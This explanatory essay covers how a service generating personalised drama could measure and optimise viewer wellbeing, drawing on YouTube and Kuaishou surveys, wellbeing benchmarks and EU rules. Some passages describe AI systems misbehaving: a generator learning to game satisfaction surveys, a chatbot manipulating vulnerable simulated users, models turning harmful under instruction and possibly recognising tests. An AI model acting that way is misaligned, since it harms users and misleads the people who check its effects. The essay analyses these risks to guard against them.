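A drama service could settle much of the remaining uncertainty by running a trial like those of AI companions. It could randomly assign some viewers to episodes that end with the case solved and others to episodes that end on a cliffhanger, and run the test for months alongside a holdout group. It would ask viewers each morning whether they had enjoyed the episode, and each evening how much they wanted the next one. If viewers came to want the next episode more but enjoy the episodes less, the service would have evidence of a problem that would look like success in its viewing figures.

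## Measuring whether a viewer is better off

If a service asks Dana each morning whether she enjoyed last night's episode, her answers measure her enjoyment, but she could enjoy every episode and still be worse off by spring. Other questions might lead to a different conclusion about the same evenings, because each question is based on a view of what makes a life go well.

### What each question assumes

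On a hedonist view, a life goes well to the extent that it feels good. On a desire-based view, people are better off when they get what they want, or what they would want after some thought. Some philosophers hold that people's own judgement of their lives as a whole determines how well off they are. On an objective-list view, certain things, such as friendship and good character, make a life better whether or not the person enjoys them.

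| Measure | Sample question | View that fits it best |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of a video or session | Are you satisfied with this video? | Hedonist |
| Regret, or "time well spent" | Was last night's viewing a good use of your time? | Desire-based |
| Repeated mood sampling | How happy do you feel right now? (at random moments) | Hedonist |
| Loneliness scale | How often do you feel that you lack companionship? | Hedonist or objective-list |
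| Life-satisfaction scale | Do you agree that in most ways your life is close to your ideal? | The person's own judgement |
| Harvard flourishing measure | Do you understand your purpose in life? | Objective-list |

These measures can rank the same evenings differently. Suppose Dana spends Tuesday on a bleak film about a dying father and Wednesday on three light comedies. Mood sampling would score Wednesday higher. Asked the next morning, Dana might rate Tuesday higher if the film moved her to ring her father and she can't remember the comedies. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, describe athletes who feel pain in the gym and pride at a personal record, and people who enjoy scrolling and snacking while knowing it isn't good for them.

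The Harvard measure is the broadest in the table. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) describes its five domains: happiness and life satisfaction, health, meaning and purpose, character, and close relationships. Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, chose things that nearly everyone wants and that people value for their own sake. Each domain has two questions. The character questions cover doing good in all circumstances and giving up some happiness now for more later. The second is close to Dana's problem at ten to eleven. A longer version adds questions about worries over money, safety, food and housing.

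Because this measure averages across several domains, it can hide a decline in one of them. If nightly viewing lowered each of Dana's answers to the two relationship questions by one point out of ten and changed nothing else, her average over the ten questions would fall by only 0.2. A service that used this measure would do better to look at each domain separately.

### YouTube's stars

YouTube has the longest public record of asking viewers what they thought of videos and using the answers to rank them. It once relied on clicks, but people often clicked on videos that weren't what they wanted. In 2012 it added watch time to its ranking, and views immediately fell by 20%, according to a YouTube post about its recommender. Watch time was also a flawed measure, because people stay up late watching things they later regret.

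In January 2017 YouTube began using a large survey. Arab News reported that the company was asking nearly 10% of users about videos they had watched. One version offered answers from "one of the best" to "one of the worst". Jim McFadden, an engineer on the recommender, had been impressed by a recorded speech and realised that YouTube's data held almost nothing about how much he had liked it. He also worried that many people felt the hours they spent each night watching sports highlights and comedy clips were a waste.

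YouTube's post describes a survey that asks viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. The video counts towards "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives it four or five. Most people never answer, so YouTube trains a model on the answers it does get to predict how everyone else would have answered. To test the model, it compares the predictions with real answers kept out of the training data.

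Suppose 80% of survey respondents who finish a crime drama after midnight give it at least four stars. If Dana finishes one after midnight, the model will put her chance of doing the same at about 80% unless something in her record sets her apart. If she would give it fewer than four stars, the company won't find out until she answers the survey. Survey answers change how much weight the model gives each kind of behaviour, but nearly all its information about Dana still comes from her behaviour.

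Valued watch time also still rewards length. On average,

valued minutes = minutes watched × probability of four or five stars

A fifty-minute episode with an 80% chance of a high rating yields 40 valued minutes. If adding a second murder stretches the episode to 100 minutes and lowers the chance to 50%, it yields 50 valued minutes. A generator that maximised this total would add the second murder, even though Dana would be less likely to say the evening was worthwhile. An average rating per evening would avoid that problem, but it wouldn't reflect how many evenings she spends watching.

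High ratings don't show that a video is good for the viewer, either. YouTube's help page lists long-term viewer satisfaction as one of the recommender's two goals. In 2017, the company's executives acknowledged that someone might rate a film about a faked moon landing among the best of the week, and the system would then recommend more like it. For news and similar subjects, YouTube now gives human assessments of quality priority over satisfaction. It considers clicks, watch time and surveys to work well for music and entertainment, so a drama service copying its approach would probably not include such a check.

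### One answer a month

Kuaishou has published figures on how rarely people answer. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, describe a one-tap question at the bottom of the screen, with the answers "Satisfied", "Dissatisfied" and "Uncertain". The app shows it on about 0.5% of video views, because questions interrupt people, and users respond less than 2% of the time. For someone whose feed contains 400 short videos a day, a typical figure in the sleep-reminder trial, a month looks like this:

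- 400 × 30 = 12,000 videos, each producing at least one behavioural signal, such as how long the person watched
- 12,000 × 0.5% = 60 questions
- 60 × 2% = 1.2 answers, at most

In ordinary training, 12,000 behavioural signals would outweigh a single answer. Kuaishou's engineers therefore reserved for the answers a small set of parameters that behavioural data cannot overwrite. They also paired videos rated "Satisfied" with videos rated "Dissatisfied" and trained the main ranking model to rank the "Satisfied" video in each pair higher.

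The engineers tested the result for seven days in two parts of the app. Satisfied answers rose by 0.9% in one and 0.5% in the other, dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%, and watch time rose by about half a percent in both. A company can ask people what they think without losing engagement, at least in the first week. But the engineers judged success partly by the same question they had trained on, and they did not ask anyone the next day about regret.

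Li and colleagues also found that people who said they were dissatisfied with a video had watched and interacted with it less than usual, while satisfied people had done so more. This is good evidence that users weren't tapping at random. But the answers are most useful when they differ from behaviour, as when people watch to the end and wish they hadn't. Kuaishou's question is poorly timed for these people because it can appear after seven seconds or at the halfway point, before a viewer of a murder mystery knows whether the ending works.

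### When nobody else has seen the episode

At Kuaishou's rates, a video with a million views gets up to 100 survey answers, enough to estimate the share of viewers who were satisfied to within about eight percentage points. An episode made for Dana has only one viewer. If she watches one episode a night and the service asks as rarely as Kuaishou does, she will answer about once every 27 years.

A drama service would ask more often than that. If Dana watched 30 fifty-minute episodes a month and answered after half of them, the service would have 15 answers. If it also recorded once a second whether she was looking at the screen, it would have 90,000 readings, so the imbalance would remain.

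The service could pool answers across viewers by shared episode features, such as a slow opening or an unsolved ending. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) describes a similar approach for AI-written overviews in search results. It combines logs of users' behavior with their satisfaction scores. Pooling can show that viewers on average dislike unsolved endings, but it is less informative about Dana and works only for features that someone has thought to record. A paid panel could watch a sample of her episodes and judge the writing, but its members couldn't tell whether the story suited her, and they might learn a good deal about her from it.

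To find out about Dana herself, the service could pick each night's ending at random, solved or unsolved, and compare her morning ratings. Suppose her ratings vary by one star from night to night (one standard deviation) and unsolved endings lower them by half a star. The formula in the section on feeds then gives

2 × (2.8 / 0.5)² ≈ 63 nights with each ending

or about four months if she answers every morning. By then the generator will have changed and so may her tastes. An unsolved ending on Monday also affects how she feels about Tuesday's episode, which a simple comparison ignores.

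### How many people a test needs

Broad scales need large groups. Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations requires about 6,300 responses per group, so if 2% of people respond, the company has to ask about 314,000 people in each group.

A study needs fewer people if it surveys the same ones before and after the change. If the two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier ones roughly halves the number needed, to about 3,200 per group. Studying only the viewers likely to be affected can reduce the number much further. Suppose a new generator lowers wellbeing by half a standard deviation in 2% of viewers and leaves everyone else unaffected. The average effect is 0.01 standard deviations, and detecting it takes about 157,000 people per group. If the company could identify the vulnerable viewers in advance, it would need only 63 of them per group.

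A low response rate can also distort the result if some viewers are more likely to answer than others. Imagine 10,000 viewers, of whom 7,000 are glad they watched and 3,000 regret it. If 2% of the glad viewers answer but only 1% of the others do, perhaps because they have gone straight to bed, the company gets 140 good answers and 30 bad ones. It will conclude that 82% are glad when the true figure is 70%. Collecting more answers won't correct this error, because they will come from the same kinds of people. The company can give extra weight to answers from the kinds of people who seldom reply, but only if it has recorded how they differ from the rest.

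Another difficulty is delay, which creates what Anderson and colleagues call a credit-assignment problem. If Dana's life satisfaction drops from 7 to 6 over a month, any of thirty episodes could have contributed, as could her job, her health or the weather. Training requires information about which scene to change, and a monthly score doesn't contain it.

One answer is to predict the slow measure from quick ones, a prediction Sigerson and colleagues call a surrogate index. A service might find that bedtime regret in the first week forecasts life satisfaction six months later, and use regret from then on. But lonely people may both stay up late and be dissatisfied, without either causing the other. In a 21-month experiment on how many adverts to play at the music service Pandora, methods that relied on such correlations often misjudged the long-term effect and sometimes got its direction wrong.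 Learning the link from experiments is safer but requires many long experiments, and few platforms have run enough.

### Tests that score the model's words

Surveying people is slow, so several groups score what models write instead. Hilliard and colleagues created the Flourishing AI Benchmark for Gloo, a technology company that serves churches. The benchmark's 1,229 questions cover the five Harvard domains plus finances and faith. More than three quarters have a single correct answer. For the rest, language models acting as experts in each domain judge the reply against a checklist. A financial answer can earn marks for addressing family relationships.

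The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven domain scores (the seventh root of their product), so a weak domain lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. OpenAI's o3 ranked first among 28 models in 2025 with 72, despite scoring 43 on faith. If it had scored 10 on faith, its overall score would have dropped to 58, while an ordinary average would have fallen only from 73 to 69. The average model scored 60, and none came near the target of 90.

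Much of the ranking comes from exam knowledge. The health domain, for instance, uses questions from tests of anatomy, nutrition and professional medicine.

| Model | Health: exam questions | Health: written advice | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 78 | 92 | 72 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23 | 88 | 44 |

The judges rated advice from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, almost as highly as o3's. Evidently, advice scores well on the checklist if its tone is kind and sensible, which even weak models can manage.

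The score also depends on whose idea of flourishing the judges apply. VanderWeele considered religious community a route to flourishing but not one of its main components. Hilliard and colleagues added faith as a domain, and Gloo has since built a version with a Christian standard. In June 2026, Gloo found that none of 36 models scored above 78 on this version and that they averaged 50 on faith. According to Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative Insights Report* (2026), models score substantially lower on it than on the general version, but a secular viewer could reasonably see no loss in that.

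HumaneBench, from the company Building Humane Technology, addresses the worry about engagement more directly. It puts models in 800 situations, such as a teenager's concerns about body image, and scores them on respect for the user's attention, honesty and longer-term wellbeing, according to Digital Watch's *AI models face new test on safeguarding human well-being*. The 15 models tested in 2025 behaved acceptably by default. When prompted to disregard people's interests, 67% became harmful, and only four kept up their good behaviour, ForkLog reported. A drama service writes its own standing instructions, so a good default score offers little reassurance if the company has told the model to keep people watching.

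*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) has since combined criteria from 26 benchmarks, including adapted versions of these two. One language model played a teenager or adult who pressed for a bad response for up to six turns, and another judged whether the tested model showed a particular behaviour. The study tested ten models in 48,540 conversations.

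| Origin of the criteria | Helpful behaviour shown | Harmful behaviour avoided |
|---|---|---|
| All 26 benchmarks | 68.7% | 53.1% |
| Flourishing AI Benchmark | 80.1% | 53.9% |
| HumaneBench | 64.4% | 34.0% |
| Emotional Dependence | 62.8% | 35.0% |

The models avoided messages that might draw the user into further conversation in only one conversation out of 60 (1.7%). This figure depends on what the automated judge counted as such a message, which might include a routine offer of more help. The judge matched the majority of human experts in 83% of reviewed cases. On four criteria from HumaneBench, any two experts gave the same verdict only 44% to 73% of the time.

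Archiwaranguprok and colleagues state that they measured "behavioral proxies", not what happens to users. Their scenarios were also stress tests, so the failure rates don't indicate how often models behave badly in ordinary use. Some models may have recognised that they were being tested. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a test that also evaluates replies and was developed with more than 80 licensed experts.

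Good replies don't guarantee that people end up better off. In the British trial described earlier, most people followed GPT-4o's personal advice and were no better off than those who had chatted with it casually. The gap between the quality of the output and its benefit would be wider for drama, for two reasons. First, a judge's checklist suits advice better than art. The Flourishing AI Benchmark, for example, checks whether a response is "actionable", and a great tragedy would fail that test. Second, and more importantly, the harm may come from how much someone watches, which no score for a single episode can detect. Every one of 300 episodes could be humane, truthful and well made, and Dana could still have lost 300 evenings with her friends.

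### Getting used to it, and other distortions

Anderson and colleagues cite evidence that a gain in wellbeing often fades as people get used to its cause. Dana may give her first generated episode five stars and her fiftieth, which is just as good, three. She can get used to harm as well. After a year of sleeping six hours a night, she may think of tiredness as normal and report that her evenings are fine. It would help to compare her with similar people who don't have the service, and to record when she goes to bed, because that record doesn't depend on what she has come to see as normal.

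Adaptation is a bigger problem when a question asks viewers to compare a video with others from the same week. A viewer can call a video "one of the best" even if the whole week was poor, so if the generator's output slowly deteriorated, the answers might never change.

Comparing countries is risky too. People differ in what they value and in how readily they choose the ends of a scale, so a 7 in one country may mean the same as an 8 in another. The Global Flourishing Study, which follows about 200,000 people in 22 countries, may show how far the Harvard domains apply across cultures. A service can avoid part of the problem by tracking changes in each person's answers instead of ranking populations. But it still has to choose the questions, and a question about independence may matter less to a viewer who puts family duty first.

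Measuring wellbeing also puts privacy at risk, because a record of someone's mood and loneliness is far more sensitive than a list of the programmes they watched. The record could also help the system find users it can manipulate. The chatbot that learned to manipulate 2% of simulated users identified them from background information, and a high loneliness score would make that easier. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) warns that learning more about each user burdens marginalised people in particular with effort and lost privacy. An independent body could hold the answers and pass on only group averages. That would protect Dana, but the generator could not adjust to her own answers.

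### A generator that learns to please the survey

Once survey answers enter the training data, the generator can raise them without making viewers better off. If the service asks for a star rating as the credits roll, a warm final scene will raise ratings more reliably than a good story. For example, a character might thank the viewer by name for staying. The generator could also improve its average rating by making regretful viewers less likely to answer. This can happen without any planning, because training favours whatever came before a high rating.

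YouTube's held-back answers offer limited protection because they test the model's predicted ratings only on the kinds of videos people have already seen. A generator optimised against those predictions will soon produce episodes unlike any in the data, so the service would need fresh answers about those episodes. Accurate predictions are also not enough, because Dana might give an episode with a warm final scene the five stars the model predicted and still wish the next morning that she had gone to bed.

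A stronger safeguard is to train on one measure and keep another out of training. The service might train on star ratings and reserve the morning question, bedtimes and a loneliness scale for checking. If star ratings rise for three months while the morning answers stay flat, the generator has probably learned to raise ratings without making viewers better off. OpenAI's promised polls could have served as this kind of check for Sora, but the company has not published the answers.

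The reserved measure becomes less reliable if managers use it to choose between versions. Suppose they test 20 versions that make no difference to wellbeing, each with 6,300 people and a comparison group of the same size. By chance alone, the best of the 20 will appear to improve wellbeing by about 0.03 standard deviations, more than half the effect they are looking for. Retesting that version on new people would expose the mistake. A harder problem to correct arises when managers repeatedly choose versions that do raise the measure, because this gradually selects for whatever changes people's answers to those particular questions, even if their wellbeing doesn't improve. The service can slow this down by changing the questions from time to time, but then it loses a consistent series of results.

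Outsiders can do some of this better than the company. ImpactBench's criteria and conversations are public so that anyone can challenge them, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues suggest that developers could use such criteria in training. But a model trained on the published criteria will score well on them whatever its effect on people, so an auditor would need some that the developer hasn't seen. An auditor of bespoke drama would also need viewers, since the episodes exist nowhere else. It could recruit several thousand subscribers, copy what they watched with their consent, and question them separately at times the service doesn't know. The generator then couldn't be tuned to raise their ratings, and viewers could say they had wasted an evening without the service learning who they were.

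## Objectives that count the viewer's wellbeing

Once a service has some measure of wellbeing, however imperfect, it has to decide how the generator should use it. The simplest proposal is a minimum score. The generator still maximises viewers' feedback, such as watch time, but loses reward when an episode's wellbeing score is too low:

reward = feedback − λ × max(0, τ − wellbeing score)

The minimum is τ, and λ is the penalty for each unit by which an episode falls below it. Cheng and colleagues use a formula of the same form for Kuaishou's adverts, but it sets minimums for video quality and interest match, not for wellbeing.

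### A minimum wellbeing score

Suppose the minimum wellbeing score, τ, is 0.5 and the generator has written two episodes for Dana. Episode A adds a second murder and has a feedback score of 1.0 and a wellbeing score of 0.2. Episode B solves the murder before eleven and has a feedback score of 0.7 and a wellbeing score of 0.6. B is above the minimum, so its reward is 0.7 for any λ. A is 0.3 below the minimum, so its reward is 1.0 − 0.3λ.

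| Penalty (λ) | Reward for A | Reward for B | Episode Dana gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.7 | A |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Either |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | B |

The choice switches from A to B when λ exceeds 1. Lowering the minimum τ raises the λ needed for the switch. If τ is 0.3, A falls only 0.1 short of the minimum, so λ has to exceed 3. If τ is 0.2 or less, A meets the minimum and Dana gets A whatever λ is. A company could therefore advertise a wellbeing objective but set τ so low that the objective never changes what anyone watches.

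Errors in the score matter just as much. If a warm last scene raised A's score from 0.2 to 0.45 without doing Dana any good, λ would have to exceed 6. If it raised the score to 0.5, no penalty would be large enough.

A developer could instead add the wellbeing score to the feedback score. The objective would then reward every increase in the wellbeing score, however high it already was, which would strengthen the incentive to use tricks like the warm last scene. With a minimum, that incentive stops once the score reaches τ, but the objective also doesn't favor an episode that scores 0.9 over one that scores 0.5.

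Software can set λ, as Kuaishou's does, by raising it while episodes keep falling short, so people have to choose only τ. Kuaishou's engineers set their minimums relative to their models' earlier scores. A drama service that did the same for wellbeing would commit only to improving on its previous generator, which may have kept viewers up late. The service must also decide what period the score covers. It should cover at least the whole evening, because five episodes watched in one night could each pass on their own.

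If the company sets τ, it has to weigh Dana's sleep against its own revenue. A regulator would have to choose one value for millions of different people. Dana could set τ herself, but a wellbeing score of 0.5 would mean little to her, and she would find it easier to choose a bedtime.

### Other designs

| Design | What the system maximises | Data it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wellbeing score | Feedback, less a penalty for a low score | A wellbeing score for every candidate | The generator learns to raise the score, or the minimum is too low to matter |
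| Predicted later outcome | The viewer's predicted answer to a later question | Follow-up answers from many viewers | Predictions go wrong for new kinds of episode |
| Viewer's instructions | Fit with what the viewer asked for | A request or a setting | Most people set nothing, or want something else by eleven |
| Limits on preference shift | Feedback, less a penalty for changing the viewer's tastes | A model of how tastes would otherwise develop | The system prevents changes the viewer would welcome |
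| Fixed limits | Feedback, within rules on endings and length | Almost none | The generator finds a hook that the rules allow |
| No reaction data | Fit with the request and general quality | Requests and perhaps ratings | Stories are duller, or staff select versions by watch time anyway |

A service can combine several of these. For example, it could maximise a predicted morning rating, follow Dana's instructions and never exceed a fixed length.

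#### Rewarding tomorrow's answer tonight

Dana's verdict on an evening comes too late to show the generator which scene to change. Anderson and colleagues describe three ways to give a chatbot earlier signals. The least demanding is to score each reply for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping a user to live with uncertainty. Researchers would first have to check that these features predict outcomes that matter. A more demanding method trains a model to use the first part of a conversation to predict how it will turn out. The most demanding method compares whole conversations and favours those that people regret less.

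In the prediction method for drama, a model estimates after each scene how likely Dana is to say the next morning that the evening was well spent. The reward for the scene is the change in that estimate.

| Point in the story | Estimate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | – |
| After the opening | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| After a slow interrogation | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| After a second murder | 0.85 | +0.20 |
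| Next morning, when Dana says no | 0 | −0.85 |

The model's estimate for the second murder was wrong, but the rewards still add up to −0.60, which is the final outcome of 0 minus the starting estimate of 0.60. Errors in the intermediate estimates cancel out once Dana answers. This technique, called potential-based shaping, gives more frequent rewards without changing which behaviour is best overall. But if Dana never answers, the rewards add up to +0.25 and training favours the second murder.

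The technique also doesn't specify which question to ask in the morning. Companies that tried to optimise recommenders for the long term mostly settled for retention (see the theory section). *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* adds that diary studies and surveys that follow people over time are hard to run on a large scale. Their results usually arrive after developers have finished a model and rarely influence the training of the next one.

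#### Instructions set in advance

At nine, Dana could ask the service for a story with one murder that is solved by eleven. If the generator's training still rewards watch time, it may solve the murder by eleven but end the episode with a phone call about a new case, which could keep her watching. Software outside the generator could check that the episode ends on time and leaves no major question open.

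Google's page about YouTube's custom feeds gives the example of someone who asks for meditations of under ten minutes to unwind after work. The request shapes the custom feed and expires after 30 days of inactivity. YouTube still learns from what the person watches there, because those videos are added to their ordinary watch history and may affect their main recommendations. Sora's users could also describe the feed they wanted, but its ranking still drew on likes and views. A drama service would need to decide whether a viewer's request or behaviour takes priority when the two conflict.

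Writing detailed instructions also takes work, as the participants who built their own Bluesky feeds found. El Malki and colleagues describe a system called Locus that requires less effort, asking people to choose a purpose for each session, such as learning or socialising. Dana could choose between "asleep by eleven" and "no plans tomorrow" in a second or two.

A viewer who has set a finishing time may change her mind shortly before it. If the service lets her cancel the limit with one tap, the limit offers little protection against impulse. If the service refuses, she can't stay up even when her sister is visiting and they both want to see the ending. The service could instead ask her to choose a new finishing time, which would make her decide how much longer to watch.

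#### Limits on changing tastes

A penalty for preference shift would stop the generator from making Dana easier to please. *Constructive Alignment*, described earlier, proposes limiting both the size of each shift and the total change. Suppose a service measures her taste for cliffhangers on a scale from 0 to 1 and allows it to rise by 0.02 a week. Her score could go from 0 to 1 in 50 weeks. If the service also limited the total change to 0.2, the rise would have to stop after ten weeks at that rate.

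Such a penalty would also make the generator less likely to introduce her to new things she might come to like. It would be more practical to compare viewers of the live generator with a group who watch a frozen version, and to investigate if only the live group's tastes narrow. Staff could also ask viewers whether they welcome the change.

#### Real endings and withheld reactions

Fixed limits are the easiest design to introduce because they don't require a wellbeing score. A service could finish every story, stop after an agreed number of episodes and never ask viewers to stay. Outsiders could check these rules by watching episodes. The system itself has to follow the limits. Telling viewers to sleep is not enough, since the Chinese platform's reminders increased late-night use.

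Training would still push the generator toward other ways of raising its score. If it cannot prolong tonight's episode, it may learn to make Dana desperate for tomorrow's. Companies would also argue about definitions, since a serial needs some unanswered questions. One workable rule would require each episode to resolve the main question it raises but let characters and relationships continue. It would rule out introducing a second murder at ten to eleven but allow the detective's divorce to last all season.

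Withholding data on viewers' reactions would keep the generator from learning such tricks. The strictest version would exclude all viewers' behaviour from its training. A milder one would withhold data on whether Dana looks away or reaches for the remote, so that the generator could not change a scene to hold her attention. It could still learn from millions of people what keeps an audience watching, which was how Chai lengthened its conversations.

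Viewers may lose little enjoyment, as the trials of chatbots with memory suggested. But reactions also help developers find scenes that don't work. A service could keep deliberate reactions, such as a request to change a scene, and discard passive ones, such as how long someone watched. Chai's retention results suggest this choice might even make commercial sense.

### The case for a wellbeing mode

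In their August 2026 position paper, Anderson and colleagues propose that every provider of large language models offer at least one opt-in mode trained and tested for long-term wellbeing. The ordinary objective would remain for tasks such as coding, where people can judge success immediately. In the new mode, users would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them. When the assistant disagreed with a user, it would briefly explain why, and the user could overrule it. Providers would repeat the wellbeing tests after every major update.

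Their argument concerns advice, where a pleasing answer can lead to a bad decision. Entertainment is largely meant to please, so the argument applies better to when a story ends than to what happens in it. A coach may help Dana by challenging her reasons for leaving her job, but few people want a crime drama to challenge their decisions.

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, published by researchers at Google in November 2026, reviews evidence on how repeated use of chatbots may affect thinking, relationships, emotions and people's sense of control over their lives. Many of its examples, such as professionals who lose skills they no longer practise, have no close parallel in watching drama, but its general proposal still applies to drama. Developers would have several objectives covering different periods, including people's immediate preferences, and would have to identify where these conflict.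 They would also state whose welfare counts and over what period.

Both papers also recommend objectives that count people other than the user. If Dana and her colleagues each watch their own story, they can't discuss the same one at lunch, and a score based only on her evening would not include that loss. A service could make one episode for a group of friends when they ask for it. The effect of a whole country having fewer stories in common would be harder to measure.

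Anderson and colleagues discuss four opposing views. One is that training on immediate preferences is the right default, because most people like the result and would find a wellbeing objective intrusive. They reply that the default can stay and the wellbeing mode can be optional. But people who watch on impulse may never switch it on. When Meta hid like counts by default, far more people kept them hidden than had chosen to hide them before.

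Some argue that long-term outcomes are too hard to measure, and that trying would encourage surveillance. Anderson and colleagues accept the difficulty and call for collecting small amounts of voluntary data with privacy protection. They add that companies already affect long-term outcomes by optimising for engagement, and that nobody checks those outcomes. This justifies measuring them, but not training on a bad measure of them. Until a service has a reliable measure, limits on endings and length are safer.

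Some people think that better product design is enough, without changes to training. Others reply that a system trained for approval will keep undermining features such as reminders and mode switches, and that later optimisation may weaken them. The trial of warm and cold chatbots supports part of this, since strongly steered models hardly changed their manner when simulated users asked them to. But a hard limit on running time works however the generator was trained. The remaining objection, that counting wellbeing is paternalistic, is the most serious one for entertainment.

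### Whose idea of a good evening counts

A company that scores stories for wellbeing may favour gentle, improving ones, and its staff can't easily judge whether a bleak film or a third comedy would be better for someone they have never met. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* notes that standards of wellbeing vary between cultures. Adults are also entitled to waste an evening, and Dana might resent a service that decided she had watched enough.

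The technology-policy think tank ITIF (2026) made a related objection to the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law the European Commission proposed in November 2026. Patrick Grady, ITIF's head of European tech, said the Commission could cite no clinical evidence that the features it calls addictive cause addiction. He also said that if "compulsive" or "excessive" use makes something addictive, books and television might qualify.

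He is right that a gripping novel can keep people up, but its next page stays the same when the reader looks at the clock. A service can also deprive people of sleep they wanted without causing a diagnosable disorder, so the lack of clinical evidence of addiction doesn't settle whether the design is fair to them.

Engagement has one advantage over wellbeing as an objective. A company can count minutes without holding any view of the good life, and it is harder to hide moral disapproval in a count of minutes than in a wellbeing score. But engagement is not neutral. An objective that counts every minute equally gives the hour Dana planned to watch the same weight as the hour she spent failing to stop. This favours her impulses over her plans, which benefits the company if the service sells adverts.

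Every service that generates stories has to choose a standard for scoring them. The least paternalistic standard is Dana's own judgement. The service asks her what she wants from the evening, lets her change her mind and does nothing to make leaving harder. It doesn't have to decide whether murder mysteries are good for her. If she sets no preference, the service still needs a default, and an episode that ends when its story does seems easier to defend than one that continues until she falls asleep. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that defaults and labels can steer people even in an opt-in system, and want someone to audit both.

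### Children

Letting viewers decide for themselves is harder to justify for children, who have less experience judging what they will regret. A ten-year-old's request for another episode shows what the child wants now but is poor evidence of what the child would endorse later. Developers therefore have more reason to set fixed limits for children and less reason to rely on children's instructions or ratings.

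Parents can set some of those limits if they know what their children use. Galissaire (2026), in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, reports a YouGov survey in which 40% of French 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly. Parents' estimates put the figure at 26%. Of the children that age who used generative AI, 14% said they confided in it. A parental setting that is off by default would stay off in many families because the parents don't know there is anything to set.

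In *A childhood free of exploitation* (Child Helpline International, 2026), a May letter to the EU's consumer commissioner, campaigners asked for addictive features to be off by default for children. They included "AI-driven emotional reinforcement" among the features that may do harm, a description that could fit a cartoon character who praises a child for staying.

The KIDS Act, which the European Commission proposed in September 2026, would introduce several such limits. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, explains that social media and video-sharing platforms could no longer use designs likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors, such as autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications that pull children back, and rewards they lose if they stay away. The protections would apply to every user unless the provider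 had established that the person was over 18. Children aged 13 and 14 would have restricted accounts, supervised by a parent or guardian, with limits on screen time.

AI companions open to minors would also have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", as Roeingh (2026) reports in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* Roeingh asks how a provider could test for a harm that may appear only over time. Researchers would have to follow children for months, and could hardly expose some of them to a design they expected to cause dependence. They could more safely test whether removing a feature helps children who already use it.

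Two US Senate bills take a similar approach to chatbots. The *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026) would require safety by design, parental settings and independent audits for certain AI systems, and would ban advertising aimed at children. The *CHATBOT Act* would require family accounts for children and parental consent for teenagers.

### Who would adopt such an objective

An ad-funded service would usually lose money by helping Dana to stop. Suppose a wellbeing mode cuts her viewing from three and a half hours an evening to two, and each hour earns the service 20 cents after costs, as in the earlier example. The service would lose 30 cents an evening, or $9 over thirty evenings. To make up the difference, it would have to charge Dana $9 a month for the mode.

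Subscription services have a better reason to try such an objective, because viewers who don't regret their evening may be more likely to renew. A public broadcaster could adopt one as part of its duty to its audience, and a children's service could advertise it to parents. Flourish, the companion app that never pleaded with users to stay, belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated purpose besides profit. One small app is weak evidence that such a company could pay for video, which costs far more to generate than text.

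Large companies may not count viewers' wellbeing until the law requires it. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, major technology companies and industry associations lobbied to weaken or halt the Digital Fairness Act (the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre has a summary). A rule that applied to every service would weaken one commercial objection, that a service that ends its stories on time risks losing viewers to a rival that doesn't.

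### What the law covers

Some existing and proposed rules would affect parts of Dana's evening, but the main ones in the EU, California and China don't require entertainment generated for one viewer to serve the viewer's wellbeing. Most apply to platforms where people share content, to interfaces, or to characters that hold conversations.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, already requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to users. In February 2026, the European Commission (2026) preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the law. Computer Weekly's *European Commission* reports the Commission's reasoning that infinite scroll and autoplay put people into "autopilot mode". In July, the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Instagram and Facebook, including their "highly personalised recommender systems" among the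 features of concern, according to Slaughter and May's *Meta joins TikTok in the Commission’s crosshairs over addictive design*.

The DSA's platform rules apply to services that store content provided by users and distribute it to the public, so they could cover a shared feed of generated clips, such as Sora's. They probably wouldn't cover an episode that a company makes for Dana and shows only to her, although it could be more personalised than anything on TikTok.

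The proposed Digital Fairness Act would apply more widely, to any business that sells to consumers online. It would ban interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. The Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text, and the rules would apply twelve months after the Act entered into force.

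Two of its details matter for Dana. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that continuing to use a service would count as a "transactional decision", the kind of choice that consumer law protects from unfair influence. So her decision at ten to eleven would qualify. They also note that a person could be vulnerable because of their circumstances, as well as their age or disability. That could help someone whom a generator had targeted during a bereavement, provided that someone noticed the targeting.

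It is less clear whether the plot of a drama could be part of an "interface". Autoplay and notifications are separate from the story, and a regulator can see them on the screen. A murder that the generator adds because Dana has reached for the remote is part of the story. Lawyers for the service would probably call the murder artistic content, and the regulator would need the system's records to show why the generator added it.

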